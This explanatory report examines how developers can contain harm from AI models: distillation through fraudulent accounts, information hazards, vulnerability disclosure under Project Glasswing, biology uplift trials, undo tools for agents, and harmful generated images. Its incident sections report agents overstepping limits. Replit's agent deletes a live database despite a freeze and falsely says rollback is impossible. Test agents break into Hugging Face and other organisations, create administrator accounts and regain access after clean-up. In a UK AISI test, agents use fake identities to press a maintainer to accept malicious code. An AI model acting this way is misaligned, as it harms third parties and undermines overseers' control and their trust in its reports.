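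Anthropic has accused Moonshot of secretly passing some of its customers' requests for Kimi models to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports Anthropic's count of almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also says that Moonshot stored some of the conversations and used them to train a reasoning model (Хакер's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026)). In July, before Anthropic published these claims, Moonshot denied that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation.

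If the account is accurate, the users also lost privacy. They may have written about their work or health with no reason to think a second company was receiving it, and they can't ask that company to delete records they don't know it has.

OpenAI now requires companies to get its approval before reselling direct access to its models. A company that only builds a model into a feature of its own app doesn't need approval. The rule can't recover conversations that resellers have already stored.

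### After the copying

Bans are the quickest response. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands, some in less than two hours. But Just Security notes that new accounts took the place of Anthropic's banned ones within hours, and a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Bans make copying more expensive and may slow it if replacing an account costs the copier more than banning it costs the developer.

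Companies can make bans more effective by sharing what they know. One developer may see only a few odd accounts, while a cloud host and two competitors see others from the same network. The agencies recommend sharing internet addresses, query volumes and timing patterns. OpenAI passed the findings from its July campaign to the government and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such sharing might have made it harder for Z.AI to switch to another company's model when Fable 5's safeguards hindered it.

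In principle, a court could go further by awarding damages or ordering a company to delete the student model, much as the FTC made Everalbum delete its face-recognition models. An American court would struggle to enforce such an order against a company in China. If the company had already published the student's weights, deleting its own copy would change very little.

OpenAI also supports a law that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign companies that extract American models' abilities. Sanctions might deter future extraction by making it cost more than it saves, but a sanctioned company would still have the data it collected and the model it trained.

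Limits on chip exports, which OpenAI and Anthropic both favour, are unusual among these measures because they can hinder someone who has already collected a model's answers. Training a large student model on millions of transcripts takes a lot of computing power. The limits do much less against small, specialised student models, which need fewer chips and may be enough for a single harmful purpose.

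## Containing hazardous information a model has given out

A copier needs thousands of a model's answers to train a student model, but a single answer can do harm if it contains a working password or a method for making a poison. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The definition excludes falsehoods, such as an invented dose of a medicine. A developer can send a correction to people who have read a falsehood, but has no comparable remedy for people who have read something true and dangerous.

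Bostrom also separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards. An idea can be hazardous without any details, because a skilled person may need to know only the general approach, or that something is possible, to work out the rest. Ideas are harder to contain than data. A classifier can recognise a known password in a model's answer, but a useful hint can be worded in almost any way.

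### Which information can lose its danger

A stolen password is worthless once its owner changes it, and a software flaw is of little use to an attacker once everyone has installed the fix. But nobody can make a medical diagnosis private again after the wrong person has read it, and knowledge of how to make a weapon remains useful.

In each case, the developer first searches the logs for whoever received the information. This works only for a closed model, and only while the logs exist, which is 30 days for Claude Fable 5. The search has to cover different wordings, since a model rarely words an answer the same way twice. If an account belongs to a company whose app serves thousands of people, only that company can identify who asked.

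Next, the developer stops the model from repeating the information, usually with a new classifier. The developer should save the relevant logs before deleting any conversations, because deletion may destroy the only record of who received it. After that, the developer can warn the people at risk and try to shorten how long the information stays useful.

| Information | Whom to warn | How to shorten its useful life | What remains |
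|---|---|---|---|
| Password or access key | Its owner | Change it and log out everyone who used it | Anything an intruder did or copied before the change |
| Software flaw | The software's maintainers, in private | Repair the flaw and get users to install the repair | Earlier break-ins, and machines that nobody updates |
| Private fact | The person it concerns | Usually impossible, though people can change a phone number or move house | Everyone who has learned it |
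| Method for making a weapon | Authorities who can look for the recipient | Impossible, though governments and companies can restrict materials and prepare defences | The knowledge |

The most urgent step depends on what the model gave out. The owner of a leaked password should change it before anyone searches the logs, because that takes minutes and works no matter who has the password. The same applies to a password that an AI agent has read while working through somebody's files. If a chatbot has given a woman's new address to a violent former partner, the first step is to warn her. If the information is about a weapon, finding the recipient matters most because nobody can make that person forget it. The developer can close the account and contact the police, although the recipient may turn out to be a worried student or a novelist.

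### Unlearning changes the model, not its readers

A developer can also try to make the model forget the information through unlearning. In a common version, the developer collects some text that the model should forget and some that it should still handle well, then looks for the weights θ that minimise

L_keep(θ) − λ × L_forget(θ)

L_keep is the model's error when it predicts the text to keep, L_forget is its error on the text to forget, and λ sets how much weight the training gives to forgetting. Because of the minus sign, training lowers L_keep and raises L_forget. L_forget can grow without limit, so developers usually cap it or stop training early. If the forgetting goes too far, a model that gets worse at describing a dangerous virus may also get worse at describing the vaccine.

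Suppose a model explains an unrepaired software flaw to 40 users, and the developer then uses unlearning to remove that knowledge from the model. If this works, later users get nothing useful about the flaw, but the first 40 still have the explanation in their notes and chat histories. A classifier that blocks such answers can't remove those copies either, but it takes less time to build. Unlearning may still be worth adding, because anyone who gets past the classifier with a jailbreak would then get less information from the model.

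Unlearning is probably safer in a closed model than in one with published weights, because outsiders can't retrain a closed model to restore the unlearned knowledge unless its developer sells retraining as a service.

### How a software flaw gets repaired

Software companies have decades of practice at making hazardous information harmless. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and publish a fix. By convention, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder makes the flaw public 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after the fix comes out, if that is sooner. The delay gives users time to update.

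Publishing a repair also endangers anyone who doesn't install it. Attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw that the maintainers fixed, and use it against machines that still run the old version.

Organisations often take a long time to repair known software flaws. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that a US government list identifies as already used by attackers. The organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The surge in AI-assisted flaw finding came after Verizon collected its data, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so it can't explain the decline, but it will probably add to the existing backlog.

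Attackers have meanwhile become much faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the first attack on a flaw came, on average, 63 days after the release of a patch in 2018, 1 day before it in 2024 and about 7 days before it in 2025. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could greatly lower these averages, so they don't show how soon a typical flaw is attacked. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm behind the estimates, does not attribute the breaches of 2025 directly to AI.

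In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before a fix existed. Three more exploited it after Microsoft released fixes in late July, presumably by attacking customers who hadn't yet installed them.

Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw found by its Mythos Preview model. If a typical organisation then takes another 43 days to install the repair, an attacker who learned of the flaw on the first day has 57 days to use it. These figures come from different groups of flaws, so the total is only a rough guide, but it suggests that faster installation would help most. Halving the installation time would save about three weeks, compared with one week for halving the time taken to write the repair. The vulnerabilities that the jailbroken Fable 5 identified still had to be repaired, and the repairs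 installed, whether or not the model was online.

Installing a security patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already broken in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes hidden access that lasted nearly 400 days and often survived an ordinary clean-up. An organisation that keeps logs for the usual 90 days can't work out how such an intruder got in or what they took.

### Project Glasswing as a head start

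Anthropic tried to let defenders start this work before attackers had a comparable tool. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release publicly. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

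About 50 partners had access at first. In June, Anthropic added roughly 150 more, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months. By that estimate, defenders had until sometime between December 2026 and June 2027.

After a month, partners with their own engineers had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

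Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and change and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The May figures below for reports and repairs come from a copy of Anthropic's disclosure dashboard that Coopersmith sent to a security mailing list (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself.

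| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and repairs by about 3, so the number of reports without a repair rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear this backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

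Some of those reports describe flaws that don't exist. Anthropic (2026) says it sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers and that these may include false alarms. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers don't intend to repair, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, has assessed 25 reports from Anthropic. He found no vulnerability in 19 and rated the other six as low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). One project is a small sample, but each false report took time that its maintainers could have spent on a real flaw.

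The counts don't show how many flaws defenders repaired in time. Anthropic warns that published repairs may not be widely installed, and it gives no installation figures. VulnCheck, a security company, tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low figure is reassuring, but it excludes attacks that nobody has noticed and the thousands of findings that Anthropic still keeps secret.

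VulnCheck counts only 217 repaired flaws because it relies on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which gained just 15 more such entries between September and November. Anthropic counts every repair it knows of, for a total of 629, but even that is disappointing after seven months.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic can't publish the details of an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers. Its ledger partly solves this problem by listing a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This proves what Anthropic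 wrote down and when, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

Anthropic made a similar compromise over what its partners may say. Their agreements at first included confidentiality terms, but ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that partners can now share findings with affected companies, governments and the public. Telling fewer people about a flaw makes it less likely to leak, but companies can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about.

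The main shortage is now of people to check and repair flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes the company as being "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By contrast, businesses that used a public Claude model on their own code repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could change the code themselves and had staff to do it. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that open-source maintainers can request, but the maintainers have to sort real flaws from false alarms themselves. Paying maintainers to check and repair the flaws already found would probably make better use of the head start than finding another 10,000.

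### How much a model helps a novice in biology

Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that users can install within weeks, so it matters more whether a model's answers help anyone do harm in the first place. Hong and colleagues tested this in the largest public randomised trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with access to large language models or a group with only the internet. Both groups attempted a core sequence of laboratory tasks that have legitimate uses but could also help someone planning harm.

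About four of the novices with models completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with about five of those without (6.6 per cent). One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal.

The trial is therefore weak evidence about the full sequence, but the results for the separate tasks are a little more informative. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five. From the combined data, the researchers estimated that access to models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are thus consistent with anything from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows a beginner how to handle the equipment.

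Models help far more with work that people do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks that needed no laboratory. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so users who learn to ask better questions could gain more.

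Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. The laboratory trial could not rule out such help either. It used models from mid-2025, and both the models and their users have had more than a year to improve. A reviewer would learn more from repeating the trial with current models and more participants than from another written test.

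### If the information is already public

A model can make someone more dangerous by repeating public information if it selects what is most useful for doing harm. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and that drawing attention to an especially potent one increases the risk even if it is already known. He calls this an attention hazard. For example, a model that picks the most promising of a thousand public papers saves its user the search. The common objection that the information is already in libraries and on the internet is a good argument against blocking a single well-known fact, but it overlooks this help with selection.

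A model can also help with troubleshooting. A scientific paper describes an experiment that worked, but a beginner mostly needs to know why their own attempt failed. A model can answer that question as often as they ask it.

The need for tacit skill, which people learn by practice and struggle to put into words, supports the objection, because more text may not help a novice who fails through clumsy technique. Both experiments test the objection directly, since their comparison groups could use the whole internet. It held up fairly well for laboratory work with mid-2025 models, but badly for tasks at a computer.

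Scientists had much the same argument over H5N1 bird flu. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Supporters of full publication said health officials needed the results to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Some proposed giving the details only to people with a good reason to have them, but nobody had a working system for deciding who qualified. In March 2012 the board backed publishing revised versions of both papers, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared that year.

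In 2018 a Canadian team led by David Evans published an account of making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The researchers hoped to develop a better vaccine and argued that scientists already knew such work was possible. Critics feared that their success would encourage someone to try the same with smallpox. News of the result had come out the year before, so a journal that refused the paper could have withheld only the details.

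A published paper becomes available to everyone at once, and nobody can list its readers. An answer from a closed model goes to one account and leaves a record, so a developer that acts quickly may find the only person who has it. But no editor or advisory board reads the answer before the user does.

A developer also has to be careful about what it announces. Bostrom notes that attempts at suppression often backfire, as when the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, and made it a bestseller. A public notice that includes the question that led a model to give a dangerous answer could likewise draw attention to the answer. The developer can tell the authorities and other developers privately, and publish the details once they can no longer help anyone get the model to give that answer again.

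If the recipient can't be found, the remaining defences are physical. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers order and who they are, and governments can improve disease surveillance and stockpile vaccines and protective equipment. These measures cost more than a classifier and take longer, but they also work against people who got the information from a library or from an open-weight model run without logs.

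## Reversing what AI agents have already done

An AI agent can do harm directly, whereas hazardous information does harm only when somebody acts on it. An agent can delete a file, pay an invoice or send an email within seconds. Correcting the model afterwards won't bring back the file or the money, and whether anybody can reverse the action depends mostly on what the agent did.

An agent's actions fall into three classes:

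- Exactly reversible: somebody can put everything back as it was. Most edits to a file under version control, which keeps every earlier version, belong here.
- Compensable: a second action can offset the first but can't erase it. A shop can refund a wrong charge, but the customer may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime.
- Irreversible: no second action helps much. Nobody can make a person forget a message or be sure of finding every copy of leaked data.

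*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact reversal. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever does the repair must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an agent makes a private calendar public for an hour, the calendar's owner can easily meet the first two conditions, but if any outsider looked at it during that hour, changing the setting back does not meet the third.

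An action can also become harder to reverse over time. A bank can often stop a transfer that hasn't left yet, but a day later it can only ask the recipient's bank to return the money.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use, with help from an AI system. About 62 per cent of the tools only read information. The draft list classed 31 of the other 203 as exactly reversible and put 115 in the most serious class, which includes sending content to outsiders. The figure of 31 may be too high, because Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, including all 31, and called only two of them exactly reversible. An AI system proposed most of these ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, so they are weak evidence about any particular tool. But they suggest that people who build agents can easily overestimate how much they can undo.

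### Snapshots, trial runs and delayed commitment

A snapshot is a copy of a file, a database or a whole machine from before the agent started. The operator can undo the agent's work by restoring the snapshot, but this also removes any changes anyone else has made since it was taken. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a whole file brought back the original text but erased a later edit by somebody else. Software could avoid this by comparing the file as it was before the agent's edit, just after it and at present, as long as the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits overlapped, the software left the conflict unresolved.

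The result of a database test was more worrying because the damage was harder to see. Deleting a table to undo the agent's work also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a perfect repair.

The operator also has to decide what the agent should remember. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, the text it has accumulated during the task, from the outside world. The operator can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but can restore the world only partly. If an agent pays an invoice and the operator restarts it from a point before the payment, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, describes this fault and a related one, in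 which a restored agent regains a permission that should have expired. A separate record of irreversible actions helps the software avoid repeating them. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the agent's working environment together but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, so that the agent can try something else.

A dry run previews an action without carrying it out. For example, before deleting old customer accounts, an agent could list them for somebody to check. The preview can still be wrong if the data change before the real run.

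Databases also let a program group several changes into a transaction. The changes stay provisional until the program commits them, and until then it can cancel them all at once. An operator can hold the transaction open until a person has looked at the result, but other users may have to wait, so this works better for minutes than for days. An email program that waits 30 seconds before sending a message uses the same idea.

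### Compensating for steps that nobody can cancel

A task that involves several companies can't normally use one transaction, because an airline won't freeze its records while an agent looks for a hotel. Database researchers described an alternative, called a saga, in 1987. Each step in a saga has a compensating step, such as cancelling a booking. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the third, second and first steps, in that order.

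Developers have since adapted sagas to AI agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it sets up the task, and STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions taken so that a separate undo agent can reverse them. POLAR's own method works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so the person approving the action can inspect them first.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Planarian, a similar system, depends on compensating actions being available and succeeding. If three compensating actions each have an independent 95 per cent chance of working, all three will work only 86 per cent of the time. A compensating action can also succeed but still leave a loss, as when a hotel accepts a late cancellation but keeps the deposit.

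### GoEX and checking after the action

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, combined several of these methods in one program that carries out an agent's actions. Checking every piece of code before an agent runs it is slow and difficult, so GoEX lets the agent act first, and the user then looks at the result and keeps it or undoes it. Patil and colleagues accept that for some work, such as an audit report, it may be better to check the process.

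GoEX can undo changes to files and databases in two ways. In reversal, a language model writes a second command meant to cancel the first, and GoEX tests the pair in an isolated copy. In versioning, GoEX uses a database transaction or Git, a common version-control program, to return to a saved state. Versioning is more dependable, but it takes more storage or makes other users wait.

For requests to outside services, GoEX keeps a table of which reversals have worked before. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. That may be fine for a calendar entry, but it is a poor rule for a bank transfer. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to the actions listed there.

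How much GoEX can undo depends on the access it has. A database administrator can restore the database, but a Gmail user can't restore Google's servers, so GoEX would need to copy an email before deleting it. For actions that nobody can undo, Patil and colleagues propose damage confinement, or limiting in advance what the agent is allowed to do. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or order a pizza but not use the bank account.

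Patil and colleagues count deleting a Slack message as undoing it. Waghmare and Sufi treat a message to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it, which is the safer rule because someone may already have read it. Patil and colleagues describe GoEX's design but don't measure how often its undo works.

### How often agents recover from a fault

*Always-On Agents* concluded in June 2026 that researchers often claimed recovery but rarely demonstrated it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) has since tested agents on business tasks such as renewing a subscription. Each agent did the same task twice, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment, the fault was that the service carried out the agent's request but its confirmation never arrived, as when a connection drops just after a card payment. The agent then couldn't tell whether the request had succeeded.

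Without the fault, the agents succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 trials (84 per cent). With it, they succeeded in 1,124 of those 2,406 (47 per cent). Agents that simply tried again caused a duplicate, such as a second payment, in 53 per cent of trials.

The most effective remedy required the service to check for duplicates. If an agent attaches the same unique code to both attempts, a service that checks these codes can recognise the second attempt and ignore it. The agents recovered every time on the three tasks whose services checked the codes. On five other tasks, the services had no protection against duplicates, and every trial produced a duplicate despite the code. A company using agents may therefore improve safety more by choosing services that check for duplicates than by choosing a better model.

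The main experiment used two small Llama models, with about 3 and 8 billion weights, so its 47 per cent figure is a poor guide to how well the best agents of 2026 perform. Two commercial models also did worse with faults than without them. The agents had to cope with a lost confirmation but never had to reverse a mistake of their own, so the experiment covers less than the name *UndoBench* suggests.

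### Where approval belongs in a five-step task

Suppose a shop has charged 200 customers £10 too much and asks an agent to put this right.

| Step | Can anyone undo it? | What the shop should do first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the order records and find the customers | There is no change to undo | Limit the agent to the records it needs |
| 2. Save the list in a version-controlled file | Yes, exactly | Nothing more |
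| 3. Mark the accounts "refund due" in the shop's database | Yes, exactly, if nobody has used or changed the entries since | Take a snapshot |
| 4. Pay the refunds | Only by asking for the money back | Have a person approve the list and the total |
| 5. Email the customers | No | Have a person approve the text and the recipients |

One approval between steps 3 and 4 can cover both the payments and the emails. Approval at the start would come too early, because nobody has a list to check yet.

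If the agent misreads a column and lists 2,000 customers, a manager who expects to pay £2,000 will see a total of £20,000 and stop the agent. The shop can then restore the file and the database at almost no cost. After step 4, it would have to ask 1,800 people to return £10 each, and many wouldn't bother. After step 5, it would also have told those 1,800 people in writing that it had overcharged them.

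Step 1 changes nothing, but it gives the agent customer data that a later step could send to the wrong person. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore requires approval for any action that could send data out once the agent has read some, unless every recipient is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when the rule would have applied. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack to a particular action, and the rule would have required approval in all 29. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have required it in 18. The 11 extra cases all depend on treating a web page visit as a possible leak.

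The stricter rule added only nine requests to the 1,895 that the simpler rule generated in 1,209 harmless runs. But no person took part in the replay, so nobody knows how many of the harmful requests a user would have refused.

### A million tasks a day

Those figures come to about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run. One user might tolerate that, but a company whose agents do a million tasks a day couldn't hire enough people to review the requests. If one task in 100,000 ends in an irreversible error, the company causes 10 such errors a day, and a total of 30 if it takes three days to notice and fix the fault. In the formula given earlier, r is 10, d is 3, and both k and s are 0. Fixing the fault in half the time would prevent 15 of the errors, but the other 15 would still be permanent.

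Approval can prevent errors that a faster fix can't, as long as the company uses it sparingly. At 10 seconds each, a million approvals a day would take about 2,800 hours, which is full-time work for nearly 350 people. If only 2 per cent of tasks include an irreversible step, seven people could check those tasks. Each would see nearly 3,000 requests a day, only one or two of them wrong, and most people would soon stop reading them carefully.

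The company can make approvers' job easier by showing them the total cost or number of recipients and flagging unusual figures. It can also hold outgoing messages for an hour, which takes no staff time and gives its monitors a chance to spot a pattern before the messages go out.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The Replit case in the table below involved a product in ordinary use. The other three involved models being tested with fewer safeguards than the versions sold to customers.

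| Incident | Time until discovery | Notice to those affected | What somebody restored | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a database, July 2025 | The customer noticed | Not needed | The database | The customer's lost time |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | 8 days for OpenAI, fewer for Hugging Face | 1 day after OpenAI's alert | Servers and credentials | Copies of private code and data |
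| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April 2026 | About three months or more for the earliest case | 3 days later for two of them, longer for the third | Repairs had begun by 30 July | Whatever the models had read or copied |
| Agents in a UK AISI test target real people, July 2026 | Up to 3 days | Before UK AISI published its report | GitHub pages that the agents had altered or created | Messages that people had already read |

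The software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to LatestLY, he wrote on 18 July 2025 that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. SFist (2025) reports that Replit attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination". If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could have recovered in minutes. After an error, the operator should check the backups directly, whatever the agent reports.

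Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback, and planned a mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risk to live code. Separating the databases is probably the most useful of these, because an agent can't delete live data it can't reach.

Replit could offer a rollback because it hosted the database as well as the agent. A few days later, Vanlightly came across a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, who was trying it out. That agent works on the user's computer, where recovery depends on what backups the user has.

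### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when agents looking for the test's answers broke into Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production workers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

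Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion the next day, and made its involvement public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to step in. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigated another alert and decided they didn't need to stop the test.

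According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models. The agents had changed one private code repository, but the change never reached a live product.

The copied data are harder to deal with. OpenAI can delete copies on its own machines, but the agents also placed some private evaluation data in public datasets, where other people could have downloaded them. The agents had encrypted at least one archive first, which may have protected its contents.

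OpenAI also needed more than one attempt to clean up its own systems, which shows that removing only the first sign of an intrusion may not be enough. It took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July and later rebuilt it, but agents had regained internet access by 8 July. On 19 July, agents using another research model found material left by the earlier activity and regained administrator access. OpenAI then rebuilt the affected cluster and its database, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and by 25 July had stopped all use of the main research model. It also delayed some training runs.

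During its clean-up, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the filters on commercial models blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. It instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Filters that prevent misuse can also delay the people repairing the damage, so developers should arrange access for them before an incident.

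### Anthropic's and UK AISI's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

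One model took credentials from the first organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems before automatic security checks removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. A third model broke into a company's web application but stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

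Anthropic found all three cases by 24 July and sent notices on 27 July, but it was still trying to reach one organisation when it published its account on 30 July. The two it had reached hadn't noticed anything and, without Anthropic's search, might never have known that they had credentials to replace. Removing the package prevented further installations, but the owners of the 15 systems still had to check what the package had done to them.

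UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. UK AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers for hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

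The activity began on 25 July. UK AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. UK AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but says the outcome in several cases depended on people being alert.

Agents took such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but this is not an estimate of how often agents on sale do so. Customers normally use models with the classifiers on, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort. But deployed agents do far more tasks than agents under test, often with access to their users' live data, so even a much lower rate could produce more incidents.

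### What undo tools can't reach

Undo tools are most useful when the operator controls everything the agent touches. A programmer whose files are under version control can let an agent work for an hour without approving each step, then discard the result if it is bad. This frees much of the programmer's attention for the few steps that need it.

No undo tool at OpenAI or Anthropic could have repaired another organisation's servers. The victims had to use their own backups and staff. A company that runs agents should therefore classify an action as exactly reversible only if it can do the whole repair itself. This rule may exclude more actions than the company expects. In the runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, agents added text to files 59 times, and only 15 of these changes met the conditions for a private snapshot.

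An agent may also damage the backups. Git normally keeps a project's history in a hidden folder inside the project, so deleting the whole project also deletes its history. The operator needs a second copy under an account the agent can't use, and should practise restoring from it. The operator should also keep old backups for more than a month or two, since the earliest of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about three months.

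## Removing harmful AI-generated content that has spread

Someone who finds a fake sexual image of herself online may have to deal with dozens of websites, some of which ignore her, whereas a company whose AI agent damages a database usually knows whom to contact. There are five remedies for harmful content that has spread, but each is only partial.

| Remedy | Who can do it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
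| Stop making such content | The AI developer | Content that already exists, and other tools |
| Remove the original | The site that hosts it | Copies that people have saved or reposted |
| Find the copies | Sites that compare uploads with a list of known images | Altered copies, private channels and sites that don't take part |
| Remove search results | Search engines | The page itself, and anyone who has the link |
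| Publish a correction | The developer, the publisher or the person harmed | People who never see it, and humiliation that doesn't depend on belief |

### Stopping the images at the source

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the people shown included a schoolchild and Sweden's deputy prime minister.

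The New York Times (2026) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted. AI Forensics, a research group, studied a slightly earlier period but gave only percentages, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
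| The New York Times | Nine days | A deliberately cautious review of Grok's posts | At least 1.8 million images of women (41%) |
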